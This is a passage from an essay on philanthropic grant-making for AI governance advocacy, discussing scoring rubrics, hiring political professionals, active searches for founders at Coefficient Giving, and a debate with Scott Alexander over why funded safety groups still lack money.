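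Either approach gives considerable influence to whoever selects the ideas. The Institute for Progress has also received money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, and one of the institute's co-founders is Coefficient Giving's head of public policy. The institute's open call adds another way to propose projects, but its choices may not be very independent of Coefficient Giving's. Selection would be more independent if donors paid several groups with different politics to run such calls.

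### Scoring rubrics and political professionals

Green-Lowe wants funders to write down what they are looking for and how many points each quality is worth. He spent five years helping counties choose which homelessness services to fund. In one example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, three for getting clients health insurance and two for helping them increase their income. Independent judges scored anything harder to measure, and everyone could see the results.

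In 2025 he found no formal criteria for most AI governance grants at the five largest institutional funders. He had never learned how many meetings or changes to bills the funders expected from CAIP for about $2 million. He said he might have turned down the job or run the group differently if he had known in 2023.

If funders used a rubric that awarded points for evidence, the team's record and a route to decision-makers, it could reveal a preference for research but also make that preference official.

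| | Evidence | Team's record | Route to decision-makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 35 out of 40 | 25 out of 30 | 5 out of 30 | 65 |
| Campaign | 10 out of 40 | 25 out of 30 | 25 out of 30 | 60 |

The paper scores higher, but if the funder instead gives evidence 30 points and the route to decision-makers 40, with everything else in proportion, the campaign scores higher, by about 66 to 58. The advantage of a rubric is that advocates can see the weights and argue about them.

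Applicants will also work towards whatever earns points. A group that gets points for meetings may hold many useless ones, and giving points for bills passed would favour modest bills. Green-Lowe would let funders override the scores if they explained why in writing. This deals with part of the problem, and the written explanations would be useful even if the scores weren't.

Hiring political professionals addresses an earlier step in the pattern, grant-makers' preference for work they understand. A former legislative aide could tell whether a campaign had a plausible sponsor and whether its staff had alienated an office whose support they needed. Coefficient's US AI policy team may provide some of this expertise. Political professionals would bring their own loyalties, so a funder would want people who had worked with both parties.

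### Searches for founders

None of these methods does much to reach good advocates who don't know that anyone would fund them, but an active funder can look for such people. In an earlier recruitment notice, Muehlhauser listed gaps that included advocacy in neglected countries and ways for companies and countries to step back from a crisis. He wanted recruiters to look for founders and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

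Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in 2026 to find and fund people who could start ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient thinks many of the best candidates already work at the leading AI companies. These people could be excellent at starting an auditing group but are less likely to know how to get a bill through Congress. Unless the project also recruits in politics, it could fill many gaps and still leave advocacy's share of funding unchanged.

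Coefficient has also simplified its approvals. A typical grant now needs active support from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. An advocacy specialist therefore has fewer colleagues to persuade, but each grant depends more on two people's judgement.

Searching for founders takes much more staff time than choosing among applications. For example, a grant-maker with 40 weeks of staff time could examine 40 applications and find ten good ones, or spend ten weeks on each of four new organisations. Each new organisation would have to do 2.5 times as much good as an ordinary grant to justify the time. If the grant-maker were wrong about half the gaps these organisations were meant to fill, each of the two successful ones would have to do five times as much good as an ordinary grant.

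The funder's own opinion also matters most in active grant-making. A passive funder who misunderstands politics will reject some good campaigns, but an active one may create a bad campaign that no experienced advocate would have proposed. A founder whose whole budget comes from that funder may not want to point out the mistake. Muehlhauser says his team reshapes projects around founders' strengths and views, which should help if the founders feel able to disagree.

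Coefficient closed an open call for proposals because it needed the staff time for active grant-making. That makes sense if the call had stopped producing good proposals, but it also removes a way for strangers to tell the funder about gaps it hasn't noticed. Active grant-making is most useful for advocacy where outsiders have already identified a gap, such as a policy with no advocate, and the funder mainly needs to find someone to fill it. Keeping a small open call would take some staff time but make the funder less dependent on its own ideas.

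### Why funded groups still need money

In 2026, Muehlhauser claimed that if Coefficient hired one fewer grant-maker, millions of dollars would usually sit unused for another year. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, questioned this in a comment, giving Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as examples of groups that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hired people like Alexander for a month or two, and they moved millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that either this was easy and Coefficient could do it too, or it was hard and the fund was doing more harm than good.

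Muehlhauser mentioned groups that wanted other donors, were waiting for an assessment, offered less value than other grants, or had only recently become able to spend more. Coefficient can't check every grantee for such changes every few months. He added that his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations, which is slower than assessing applications.

That answers much of Alexander's objection, because giving more to METR can be easy while founding a new organisation is hard. But it doesn't fully explain the unused money. Alexander estimated that the five groups could have absorbed $50 million. That is a large sum even compared with what Muehlhauser expected a new grant-maker to direct in the first year, which was more than $30 million and plausibly more than $100 million. Where Coefficient thought other grants would do more good, it was choosing to wait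 for better opportunities, so having more staff wouldn't necessarily have led it to fund those groups.

The two also disagreed about who could do the job. Hazell had told Alexander that Coefficient needed fairly senior people, perhaps with six years' experience. Muehlhauser pointed to the four recent students his team had hired, though he said it needed more managers before it could take on many others. Another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. If Coefficient recruits mostly from such places, that may partly explain its shortage of applicants.

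One reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each group. Learning that a request was only waiting in a queue would help the fund without influencing its opinion of the group. If Coefficient considered other grants better, telling the fund could save it some work but might also make it less likely to support a group that Coefficient had undervalued.
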